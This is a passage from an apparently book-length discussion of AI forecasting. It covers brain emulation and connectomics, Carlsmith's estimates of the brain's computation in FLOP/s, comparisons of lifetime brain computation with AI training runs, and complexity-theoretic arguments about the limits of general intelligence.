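The philosopher Paul Thagard has made a similar argument that all real information processing uses energy, and that the amount depends on the material. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulation by Lu and colleagues of 86 billion highly simplified neurons, which ran on about 14,000 graphics chips at best 65 times slower than real time. If each chip drew 300 watts, simulating one second took more than ten million times the energy a brain uses in a second. The same processing can therefore take vastly more energy in one material than in another, although this doesn't refute substrate independence.

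Brains also appear to tolerate a lot of variation. Up to 40 or 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, yet both worms still crawl, feed and learn. So these abilities can't require an exact copy of either worm's synapses.

Nobody knows which level of detail between these extremes an emulation requires. Zanichelli and colleagues call this a central unresolved question, and estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a human brain differ by fifteen orders of magnitude depending on the answer. They think it is currently unrealistic to emulate even one neuron at the finest level, which tracks individual atoms. Such simulations usually cover billionths of a second or less, while the channels that let charged particles into a neuron can take milliseconds or longer to open and close.

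All of this makes a brain harder to copy, but Deep Blue showed that a machine can match one of a brain's abilities without copying the brain.

### Chalmers's emulation argument

Chalmers turns the possibility of copying a brain into a prediction. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. His argument, slightly reworded, is:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate that machine.
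3. An emulation of it would be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

A defeater is anything that stops people from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system of parts that interact according to laws. Every other organ seems to be one, so he expects the brain to be one too. The remaining way to deny this is to hold that something non-physical intervenes in how the brain works. Chalmers believes that consciousness is something beyond the physical, but he sees little evidence for non-physical intervention that could not be emulated. He adds that the matter is not entirely settled.

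An emulation would be AI almost by definition, because Chalmers counts something as an emulation if it simulates the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. Requiring only an approximate match also weakens Landgrebe and Smith's objection that nobody can measure a brain's exact starting state, since the emulation has to behave like a person but doesn't have to predict what a particular person will do next.

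Chalmers gives two arguments for the remaining claim, that people will be able to emulate a brain before long. First, he says that computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, so they can emulate any machine by simulating its smallest parts. This repeats the argument from universal computation and does not imply a date. Second, he says that scientists are steadily getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no apparent limit. He does not measure how fast this progress is or how much more is needed.

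So the timeline depends entirely on the words "before long". The argument would still be valid if we replaced them with "by 2035" or "within ten thousand years", though the claim about capacity would be doubtful with the first phrase and easy to believe with the second. Chalmers stipulates that they mean "within centuries". He chose this as a cautious figure because the statistician I. J. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and the inventor Ray Kurzweil human-level AI by 2030.

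Cost is a further difficulty. Chalmers notes in passing that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater, which prevents people from using a capacity they have, or as a sign that they never had it. If it counts as a defeater, his conclusion could be true even if an emulation would cost more than the world could ever pay. A forecaster has to count people as having the capacity only if they can pay for an emulation.

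In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and put the chance of it before 2100 at over one-half. He based this forecast on reasons outside the argument. He thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms and that nobody had come close, that most neuroscientists considered Kurzweil's estimates for emulation overoptimistic, and that AI researchers had a long record of failed predictions. His three decades end in 2040, which is also Ege Erdil's median for full automation.

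### Scanning and reconstructing a brain

Progress on emulation is the best check on "before long". Zanichelli and colleagues define emulation more strictly than Chalmers does. They call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs by any means, and an emulation only if it does so through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate their style, but if asked about a childhood memory not in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation of their brain would have the memory or report that it was missing.

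Emulating a brain starts with mapping its neurons and synapses. Researchers chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and trace every neuron and synapse to produce a map called a connectome. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for a fruit fly connectome, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). In September 2026 Google, the Janelia research campus and their partners published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes as the largest brain map to date. It has 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

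Brain mapping in mammals is far behind. The largest piece of mouse brain densely reconstructed so far is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, 0.2 per cent of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that imaging an entire mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of the most advanced electron microscopes running in parallel. The largest human sample, taken from a patient who had surgery for epilepsy, is also about a cubic millimetre. It makes up 0.00007 per cent of a brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A whole human brain at high resolution would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, while all the world's digital storage came to about 16 zettabytes in 2025. Compression could shrink the images up to 128-fold. These are problems of money and scale, because dead tissue does not change while it is being imaged.

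Tracing the neurons takes more work than imaging them. Software follows each cell from slice to slice, and people then correct its mistakes. For one fly brain, the corrections took 33 person-years. Mouse neurons are larger and more tangled, and correcting the nearby branches of one cortical cell takes about 40 hours. By January 2025, people had done this for only about 1,700 of the roughly 100,000 neurons in the cubic millimetre.

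The cost per neuron has nevertheless fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. In 2025 researchers reported that an AI system called PATHFINDER made correction 84 times faster on high-quality images. If the entire cost fell by that factor, which is optimistic, the total would be about $100 billion.

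### Modelling the cells and checking the result

A connectome records which neurons connect. It contains little about how strongly they affect each other, how easily they fire or which chemicals they respond to, so researchers also need recordings from living brains. Because light scatters in tissue, optical recordings cannot resolve single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres deep. The table summarises what Zanichelli and colleagues report for five animals.

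| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | Most complete model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | All, in about ten animals | About half | 136 neurons in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections unfinished | About 80% | Circuits for particular reflexes |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | All | Upper third of the brain | Whole brain, simple neurons |
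| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% | About 1% | Patches of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007% | Hundreds of cells | Full number of neurons, estimated wiring |

The worm is the most discouraging case. Almost forty years after the first connectome, the most integrated model, BAAIWorm (2024), covers fewer than half of the neurons and reproduces one behaviour, a zigzag crawl towards a chemical. Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms that could predict a worm's brain activity for about 20 seconds. Extending that to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

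Results from the fly are more encouraging. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of more than 127,000 fly neurons directly from the connectome. Every model neuron follows the same rule. It adds up incoming signals, leaks a little charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. They adjusted one number, the overall strength of synapses, until stimulating the cells that taste sugar produced the right response in a neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart. The model then got 91 per cent of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming. So a lot of chemistry can be left out, at least for short, simple responses. But unlike a real fly's neurons, the model's are silent until a researcher stimulates them.

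In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected 139,255 simulated fly neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) credits this simulation with "91% behavior accuracy", but that figure appears to come from Shiu's earlier model, which had no body. Shiu, a co-author of the 2025 report on brain emulation, holds shares in Eon. The simulated fly's synapses never change, so it cannot form memories. This is a large gap for forecasters, because an emulated chemist who could not remember the previous experiment would be of little use.

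Researchers do not agree on how to tell whether an emulation has succeeded. In ZAPBench, one of the most advanced tests, a model must predict 30 seconds of activity in more than 70,000 zebrafish neurons from the preceding 10 seconds. Some researchers propose comparing a virtual animal's behaviour with a real one's instead. Either test can mislead, because a model with many parameters can produce nearly the same output with different parameter values. For example, activity in Lu's human-scale simulation correlated at 0.75 with real brain scans across the cortex, but its builders estimated the wiring from scans that blur together hundreds of thousands of neurons, so one would not expect it to hold a conversation.

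### Why emulation did not lead

Brain emulation is the clearest route to AI in principle because engineers could copy what works without a theory of intelligence. But without such a theory, they can't tell which details they can leave out, so they would have to measure nearly everything, and those measurements don't yet exist for any mammal.

Developers of language models could start from text, a record of human behaviour that was easy to collect and already existed in enormous quantities. They aimed for what Zanichelli and colleagues call simulation, so a network could reach the right output in whatever way training found. They could also measure the network's errors at every step and correct them automatically. Chalmers had listed machine learning among the possible routes to AI, and expected the resulting systems to be easier to improve than an emulation, since copying a brain more accurately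 does not make it cleverer.

The two routes also differ in how much money they earn along the way. A language model that falls well short of human ability can still draft letters and write code, and the income helps to fund the next one. A half-finished connectome earns nothing, and even a perfect emulation of a fly brain would have few commercial uses. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They expect that only a successful mouse brain emulation would bring in massive investment for a human one.

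Emulation could still matter if machine learning stalled, but when it arrived would then depend on how quickly people could map and record a mouse brain, and nobody has a trend line for that. Machine learning already drives much of the progress in tracing neurons, and it is also changing what neuroscientists try to build. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will spend five years collecting, and notes that questions remain about whether the project is useful or feasible.

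## How much computation the brain performs

Forecasters would like to know how fast a computer an AI needs, whether it copies a brain or works quite differently. Estimates go back at least to the mathematician John von Neumann in 1958, and many are only a few lines long. The most thorough is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. Carlsmith takes the in-principle argument for granted and asks how powerful the computer would have to be.

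Carlsmith looks for a number of FLOP/s that would be enough for any cognitive task the brain performs, given the right program. He does not assume that neurons do arithmetic, and a cleverer program might need far fewer FLOP/s. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge across the river is made of steel. Someone who studied the steel bridge might become confident that 100,000 bricks would be enough, without learning the minimum needed.

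### Counting spikes at synapses

Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. A program can imitate this with one addition, which is one FLOP. The first method estimates the brain's computation by multiplying the number of synapses, the rate at which spikes reach each one, and the FLOP needed per spike.

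The brain has about 10^11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10^14 to 10^15 synapses in total. The average firing rate is less obvious. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several early estimates used 100 as the average, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for that. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and 13 would use more than the whole body does. Carlsmith settles on an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second. The first and last rows of this table are Carlsmith's, and the middle row is an illustration.

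| | Synapses | Spikes per second at each | FLOP per spike | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10^14 | 0.1 | 1 | 10^13 |
| Middle | 3 × 10^14 | 0.3 | 10 | about 10^15 |
| High | 10^15 | 1 | 100 | 10^17 |

The allowance of 100 FLOP covers details that a single addition leaves out, such as the way a spike's effect rises and fades over several milliseconds. Carlsmith thinks it also covers learning. In artificial networks, the standard training method takes about twice as much computation as running the network, and several neuroscientists he consulted favoured a similar ratio for the brain. He expects slower signals, such as chemicals that drift between cells, to add little computation.

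A program also has to work out when each neuron fires. The simplest rule, applied every 10 milliseconds, takes 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. A rule by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many of the firing patterns of real cells, takes 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which track the currents through a cell's membrane, take about 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith considers the Hodgkin–Huxley level of detail more than enough.

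His range depends heavily on counting computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Some brain simulations update every synapse every millisecond, which takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s at one FLOP per update.

### One neuron as a deep network

The best evidence for a much higher figure comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues (preprint 2019, published 2021), who trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer model of one large neuron from the cortex. Predicting the model neuron's spikes to the millisecond took a network of seven layers. When they removed one type of receptor from the model neuron, a single hidden layer was enough, so most of the difficulty came from that receptor.

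Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network performs about ten million multiply-and-add operations per simulated millisecond, or about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Simulating 10^11 neurons this way would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, two million times his central estimate for the brain.

Beniaguev and colleagues thought that a network much smaller than their seven-layer one might do the same job. The amount of computation needed to predict something also doesn't measure what it can compute. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but a hurricane cannot do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a better test, which is to teach a living neuron a task that the seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits.

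Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy at the time and now runs Anthropic, gave a reason to expect less complexity in how neurons process their inputs. A neuron receives its inputs on branches, which may do more than pass them along. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP, and a firing rule might take 10 more. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and apply a rule of their own before the cell combines the results, the total rises only from 1,010 to 1,120 FLOP. The branches form a tree, which limits how much computation they can add. They add proportionally more, though, if a program has to recompute every branch each millisecond while spikes arrive at each input only about once a second.

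### Scaling up from the retina

Another method scales up from a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he reasons that its million output fibres each signal an edge or a movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina would take about 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching all of it would take about 10^14 instructions per second.

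The retina does more than Moravec allowed for. It anticipates motion, adapts to changes in light and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict the retina's output, and Carlsmith estimates that doing this for all million optic nerve fibres would take 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives these numbers little weight because nobody has shown that the networks need to be so large.

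Carlsmith also estimates the brain's computation from the visual cortex. An image classifier that sorts photographs about as well as a person needs 10^9 FLOP per image, and people recognise about ten images a second, so it needs 10^10 FLOP/s to keep up. Suppose that this is 1 per cent of what the visual cortex does, that the visual cortex has 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons, and that fully matching human performance would take 100 times more computation. The whole brain would then perform 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith admits that he made up some of these inputs, and that asking what share of the visual cortex a classifier replaces may be like asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces.

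The inventor Ray Kurzweil used both methods. In 1999 he multiplied 10^14 connections by 200 calculations per second each to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Lennie's energy figures suggest that 200 is at least a hundred times too high for an average rate. In 2005 Kurzweil scaled up from simulations of hearing and of the cerebellum to get 10^14 to 10^15, and allowed up to 10^19 for a simulation detailed enough to reproduce someone's personality.

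### Limits from energy and communication

The brain's power supply limits how many bits it can erase per second. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is 3 × 10^-21 joules, so the brain, which runs on 20 watts, can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. An ordinary 8-bit FLOP turns two 8-bit numbers into one and so erases at least 8 bits, which would limit a computer with the same power and temperature to about 10^21 FLOP/s.

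The estimate of 2 × 10^21 from Beniaguev's network is above that ceiling, so the brain cannot be doing that much ordinary 8-bit arithmetic. But the ceiling does not prove how much computation a computer would need, because a system can in principle do long calculations while erasing very few bits. Most of the physicists and computer scientists Carlsmith asked doubted that the brain does this. A single spike in the cortex uses at least ten billion times kT, so the brain doesn't seem to operate close to the physical limit.

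The last method estimates the brain's computation from its communication. Computer scientists measure how fast a machine passes messages around a network, and the research group AI Impacts estimated that the brain passes between 2 × 10^13 and 6 × 10^14 messages per second. In the few computers the group compared, a machine that passed 1.7 billion messages per second could also do about 10^12 FLOP/s. At the same ratio, the brain would perform the equivalent of between 10^16 and a few times 10^17 FLOP/s. The brain's ratio may be different, since engineers chose the ratio in computers for their own purposes. Carlsmith did not vet this estimate.

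### Why 10^15

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is required. The 10^15 figure is the midpoint, in orders of magnitude, of the range he gets from counting synapses. It is also roughly the computation needed to run Izhikevich's rule for every neuron. He finds weak evidence from the visual cortex that the range is not far too low.

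He finds the reasons for going lower more persuasive than the reasons for going higher. Large groups of neurons often seem to represent the same few quantities, perhaps because single neurons are unreliable, and a computer would not need the duplicates. Counting a machine's parts can also greatly overstate how much it computes. Nvidia's V100, an AI chip from 2017, has 2 × 10^10 transistors that can switch about 10^9 times a second. Someone who did not understand the chip and counted one FLOP each time a transistor could switch would estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times its real speed.

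The same ignorance could make the estimate too low, if something important happens inside cells that nobody is counting. Carlsmith also warns that the experts willing to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. His estimate is a careful guess by someone who is not a neuroscientist, and should be weighed as such.

### What extra detail costs

Carlsmith's figure is for the computation needed to match what a brain can do. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) calculates that emulating a brain can require vastly more, depending on the level of detail. It also projects the years when a million dollars would buy enough computing power, extrapolating from either ordinary computers or supercomputers. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reproduces these projections.

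| What the emulation tracks | FLOP/s | Year, ordinary computers | Year, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10^15 | | |
| Individual spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| Chemical concentrations as well | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 | | |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | | |

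The 2019 projection was too early. In 2020 a million dollars bought about a hundred V100s, or 10^16 FLOP/s, which is a hundredth of the 10^18 FLOP/s listed in the row. Carlsmith also thinks the 10^18 figure is inconsistent with the method used for the other rows, since 10^15 components, each updated 1,000 times a second at 10 FLOP per update, would need 10^19 FLOP/s.

The lowest estimate in the table, Sandberg and Bostrom's 10^15, is the same size as Carlsmith's central figure, but they reach it by leaving out individual neurons. Carlsmith includes the neurons and counts computation only for spikes.

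If each FLOP erased just one bit at Landauer's limit, the high-end estimate of 10^43 FLOP/s would take 3 × 10^22 watts, about 170,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Simulating a cup of tea molecule by molecule would take nearly as much power. The brain runs on 20 watts, so nearly all of the power in the high-end estimate would go to calculating the motions of molecules, which has little to do with thinking.

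In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most participants expected emulation to require a level of detail between spiking neurons and chemical concentrations. The computation required differs by seven orders of magnitude between those two levels. The 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, which updates the 2008 roadmap, did not narrow this range.

### Is FLOP/s the right unit?

A common objection is that FLOP/s measures the wrong thing. A processor sits idle while it waits for data, and brains keep their memory in the same synapses that do the processing. When Izhikevich simulated a brain-sized network, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store its synapse strengths, so his program had to regenerate the wiring at every step. The human-scale simulation by Lu and colleagues also supports this objection. If each of its chips could do 10^13 FLOP/s, the machine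 had a nominal speed above 10^17 FLOP/s, yet it ran far slower than real time.

Carlsmith accepts this objection. His figures assume enough memory and fast enough connections to keep the arithmetic units busy, so we can't tell from them which real machine would match a brain. The objection also applies to AI chips. Jason Li's Inference Performance Index, which appears in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* for November 2026, compares hardware by memory and communication between chips as well as by FLOP/s.

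Calling any number the brain's "equivalent" is also a problem because the comparison between brains and computers depends on the task. A person multiplying two ten-digit numbers in their head uses billions of neurons to do what takes a computer one FLOP. The brain compares much better at recognising a face in a crowd. A single figure therefore has to be high enough to cover the tasks at which brains are most efficient.

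### One lifetime of computation

Someone aged 32 has lived for about 10^9 seconds. At 10^15 FLOP/s, their brain has done the equivalent of 10^24 FLOP. This is the simplest estimate of the computation needed for a newborn to become a capable adult. Carlsmith's wider range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives a total of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. One method in the biological anchors forecast starts from a similar calculation.

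Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, does about 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, and its successors are several times faster. At full speed, one H100 would take 32 years to do the lifetime computation, and 100,000 would take about three hours.

The largest training runs are far beyond that. Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest total that Epoch AI has recorded, equals the computation of one brain over 500 lifetimes, or about 16,000 years. If the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, the same total still covers five lifetimes. Training runs fall short of a lifetime only on extreme estimates of the brain's computation. At 10^21 FLOP/s, a lifetime would take 10^30 FLOP, 2,000 times Grok 4's total.

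Comparing a brain's lifetime computation with a training run treats growing up as a kind of training. Older forecasts compared brains with computers by speed alone, which measures only the computation needed to run a mind that already exists. In machine learning, training a model takes far more computation than running it once. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith mentions used 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and 10^19 to train, a billion times more. A computer as fast as a brain therefore can't do what a brain does until someone has trained a suitable program or found one some other way.

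The amount of computation needed to run a mind also matters after training. If Grok 4's training run took 100 days, for example, its chips averaged about 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s. With enough memory, the same chips could run nearly 60,000 brain-sized programs at once, each using 10^15 FLOP/s. Whoever trains the first AGI may therefore be able to run a large workforce of copies within days of finishing training.

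### What came of passing the brain's figure

Moravec expected hardware to set the pace of AI. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls concluding in the early 1970s that his laboratory's computer was hopelessly slow even for simple vision. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. In an exchange on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec whose computers he meant. Hanson suggested that if progress depended on the typical researcher's machine, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. AI companies have since given small groups of researchers access to supercomputers.

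In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec correctly predicted that cheap hardware would be powerful enough to match the brain in the 2020s. In 2020 a V100, which cost about $10,000, reached his estimate of 10^14 operations per second. Supercomputers had passed Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 in 2008. But nobody in either year had a program that could make such a machine think like a person.

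AI progressed rapidly as training runs passed the lifetime sum, but it did not reach human level. According to Epoch AI, Llama-3 70B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, took just under 10^25 FLOP to train, nearly ten times the lifetime sum. It could write fluently about almost anything, but it could not have replaced a 32-year-old professional at work. Models released over the next two years passed Turing's five-minute test and proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. AI abilities improved with no obvious jump at one lifetime or at ten, and at the end of 2026 most forecasters still place AGI in the future.

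Several explanations fit this record. The brain may perform far more than 10^15 FLOP/s. Models trained with today's methods may also learn less per FLOP than a child does. A newborn's brain also starts with structure that evolution built, which the lifetime sum leaves out. Each explanation implies a different amount of additional training compute, and more precise measurements of the brain's computation would test only the first.

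## Computable problems that are too expensive to solve

Carlsmith's central estimate implies that a single modern chip could match the brain's speed. But some computable problems would take longer than the age of the universe to solve, and some critics of AI argue that general intelligence is one of them. They draw on complexity theory, the study of how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the size of the input.

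### Growth rates, P and NP

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n on-off switches can be set to meet every condition on a list. Each condition names three switches and a position for each, and is met if at least one of the three is in its named position. Trying every setting takes 2^n attempts. By contrast, multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the school method takes about n³ steps. The table compares the two for a computer that performs 10^18 steps per second.

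| n | n³ steps | 2^n steps | Time for 2^n steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 | under a trillionth of a second |
| 50 | 125,000 | 10^15 | a thousandth of a second |
| 100 | 1 million | 10^30 | 40,000 years |
| 200 | 8 million | 10^60 | 5 × 10^34 years |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 10^301 | 3 × 10^275 years |

A computer a thousand times faster could multiply tables with ten times as many rows and columns in the same time, but it could handle only ten more switches.

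Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems with such a method. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which some method can check a "yes" answer that quickly, given the right evidence. 3-SAT is in NP because anyone who has a setting of the variables that works can check it against each condition.

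A problem is NP-hard if a tractable method for it would give tractable methods for every problem in NP. 3-SAT is NP-hard, and so is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through n cities. Most researchers believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. If they are different, no NP-hard problem has a tractable method.

Complexity classes are only a rough guide to how many steps a computation takes. A method that takes n^100 steps counts as tractable, but it needs 10^100 steps when n is 10. An exponential method that takes 1.001^n steps needs only about 22,000 when n is 10,000.

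### A lookup table that passes the Turing test

In a 2011 essay on why philosophers should care about complexity, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson applied this reasoning to Turing's test. A conversation of limited length can go in only finitely many ways, so a table could list every possible partial conversation alongside something a sensible person might say next. A program that only looked up entries in this table would pass the test.

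The philosopher Ned Block had used a similar machine in 1981 to argue that intelligent behaviour is not proof of intelligence. Aaronson was more interested in its size. Since some program certainly passes the Turing test, the open question is whether a reasonably small and fast one does.

Shannon estimated that printed English carries about one bit of information per letter, so there are roughly 2^1000, or 10^301, plausible conversations of 1,000 letters, far more than the 10^80 or so atoms in the observable universe. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which met Turing's criterion in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, takes up about 6.5 × 10^12 bits.

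The lookup table argument doesn't depend on assumptions about brains or physics, but brains are better evidence that a program of manageable size could pass a conversation test. A human brain holds a good conversation with at most about 10^15 synapses, and simulating it at roughly the level of synapses may be enough to do the same.

### Two problem-solvers that are optimal on paper

Around 2000 the AI researcher Marcus Hutter described two general problem-solvers that nobody could improve on by much, if cost were no object. The first is AIXI, an ideal agent that acts in an unknown world to collect as much reward as possible. At each turn it does the following:

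1. It finds every program that could be generating the world, meaning every program whose output matches all that the agent has observed so far.
2. It gives a program that is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^−ℓ, so a ten-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a twenty-bit one.
3. For every possible plan, it works out the reward that the plan would earn under each program, and averages the results using the weights.
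4. It takes the first action of the best plan.

No computer can carry out the first step, because some programs run forever without producing their next output, and no procedure can always tell which. *What AI Cannot Solve* (Zhang, 2026) gives the standard proof. If an infallible predictor existed, someone could write a program that ran the predictor on its own code and then did the opposite of what was predicted.

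Hutter also described a computable version of AIXI, which considers only programs up to a chosen length l and runs each for t steps. It needs roughly t × 2^l steps per turn. If l is 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, it needs roughly 10^301 × t steps. AIXI's optimality also depends on the programming language used to measure length. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that in some languages AIXI gives so much weight to worlds that punish any departure from a fixed routine that it never tries anything else.

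Hutter's second problem-solver is an algorithm for any well-defined problem, such as factoring a number. It splits its time between three jobs. The first searches all possible mathematical proofs for ones showing that some program solves the problem within some time limit. The second calculates those limits for the given input and picks the program with the lowest limit. The third, which gets most of the time, runs the best program found so far.

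For large enough inputs, this algorithm takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program that anyone could prove correct, and Hutter could bring that factor close to one. But the algorithm first has to find the proof, which adds a constant number of steps that doubles with each extra bit in the proof's length. A proof of 1,000 bits again takes at least 10^301 steps, and useful programs generally need much longer proofs. The factor of five doesn't include this constant, because the constant doesn't depend on the size of the input, but it makes the algorithm too slow to use.

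*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote. It treats Universal AI, the theory that AIXI belongs to, as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence, and calls that endpoint "theoretically well understood". The researchers use it as a formal basis for discussing machines more capable than people, and do not expect anyone to build it as specified.

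One estimate based on measured trends is that each year hardware performance per dollar improves 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold. Together these increase effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for algorithmic progress, about tenfold a year. Even at that rate, it would take about 270 years to get from Grok 4's training compute to 10^301 FLOP.

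### What hardness results leave open

Scheduling, route planning and drawing the most probable conclusion from uncertain evidence are all NP-hard in general. This doesn't show that an AI as capable as a person would need an impossible amount of computing power, because the theorems are about methods that solve every instance of a problem, and people don't do that.

A proof that a problem is NP-hard concerns methods that are correct on every input. As Zhang writes of computational limits more broadly, the lack of a general guarantee does not make each individual case unsolvable. Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve logic formulas with more than a million variables. Trying all 2^1,000,000 combinations would be infeasible, but good programs exploit the structure of real designs. Even random 3-SAT problems vary in difficulty. The hardest have about 4.26 conditions per variable, and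 with far fewer, a program usually finds a solution quickly.

Many hardness results also concern exact answers. A delivery company doesn't need the shortest possible route, and a method from 1976 guarantees one at most 50 per cent longer, as long as no detour is shorter than the direct road. In practice, programs get within a few per cent of the shortest route for millions of cities. But some problems are hard even to approximate closely. In 3-SAT, a random setting of the switches fails a condition on three different switches only if all three are in the wrong position, which has a probability of one in eight. Random settings therefore meet 87.5 per cent of such conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed improvement on that figure is NP-hard, even for lists where some setting meets every condition.

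Complexity theorems describe how hard problems become as inputs grow without limit. Chess on an n-by-n board provably takes exponential time to play perfectly, but that result does not establish how hard the game is on the 8-by-8 board on which Deep Blue beat Kasparov. People mostly deal with inputs of modest size, such as a dozen errands or a thirty-page contract.

Brains face the same limits as computers. If a computer can simulate a brain with a reasonable amount of computing power, then a person planning a week's work is not solving an intractable problem, and a machine doesn't have to solve one to do the same. A sceptic would have to hold that neurons perform computations that chips can imitate only with enormous computing power, and there is no good evidence that they do.

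### Tractable cognition

In a 2008 paper, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij turned this point into a constraint on psychological theories, which she called the tractable cognition thesis. Psychologists often describe a mental ability as a function from inputs to outputs, for example from a set of clues to their most probable explanation. Van Rooij argued that such a description can be right only if a brain could compute the function with the time and neurons it has. Many popular theories fail this test because they imply that people solve NP-hard problems in full generality.

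Van Rooij did not think that the functions had to be in P. Some problems are hard only when a particular feature of the input is large. Suppose a host with 1,000 potential guests has to leave some people out so that no two of the rest are enemies. Trying every guest list takes 2^1000 attempts. But if leaving out 20 people would be enough, the host can pick any pair of enemies, try leaving out each one in turn, and then repeat with the remaining guests. Twenty rounds produce about a million cases, however many guests there are. Van Rooij proposed that human abilities are tractable in this sense, because the situations people face keep that feature small.

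Van Rooij's argument undercuts the common reply to hardness results that the brain "just approximates". Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximate reasoning about probabilities is NP-hard in general, and van Rooij and two colleagues argued in 2011 that approximation alone therefore cannot rescue theories that describe the mind as calculating probabilities. A theorist also has to say which structure in the world makes the task easy. For AI, hardness results give a reason not to believe in a machine that always makes the best decision, and Genewein and colleagues likewise caution that superintelligence would not be omnipotent. But the results don't prevent a machine from matching people, who rely on the same kind of structure in the world. Whether training can find a suitable program with a feasible amount of computation is a separate question, with hardness results of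 its own.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

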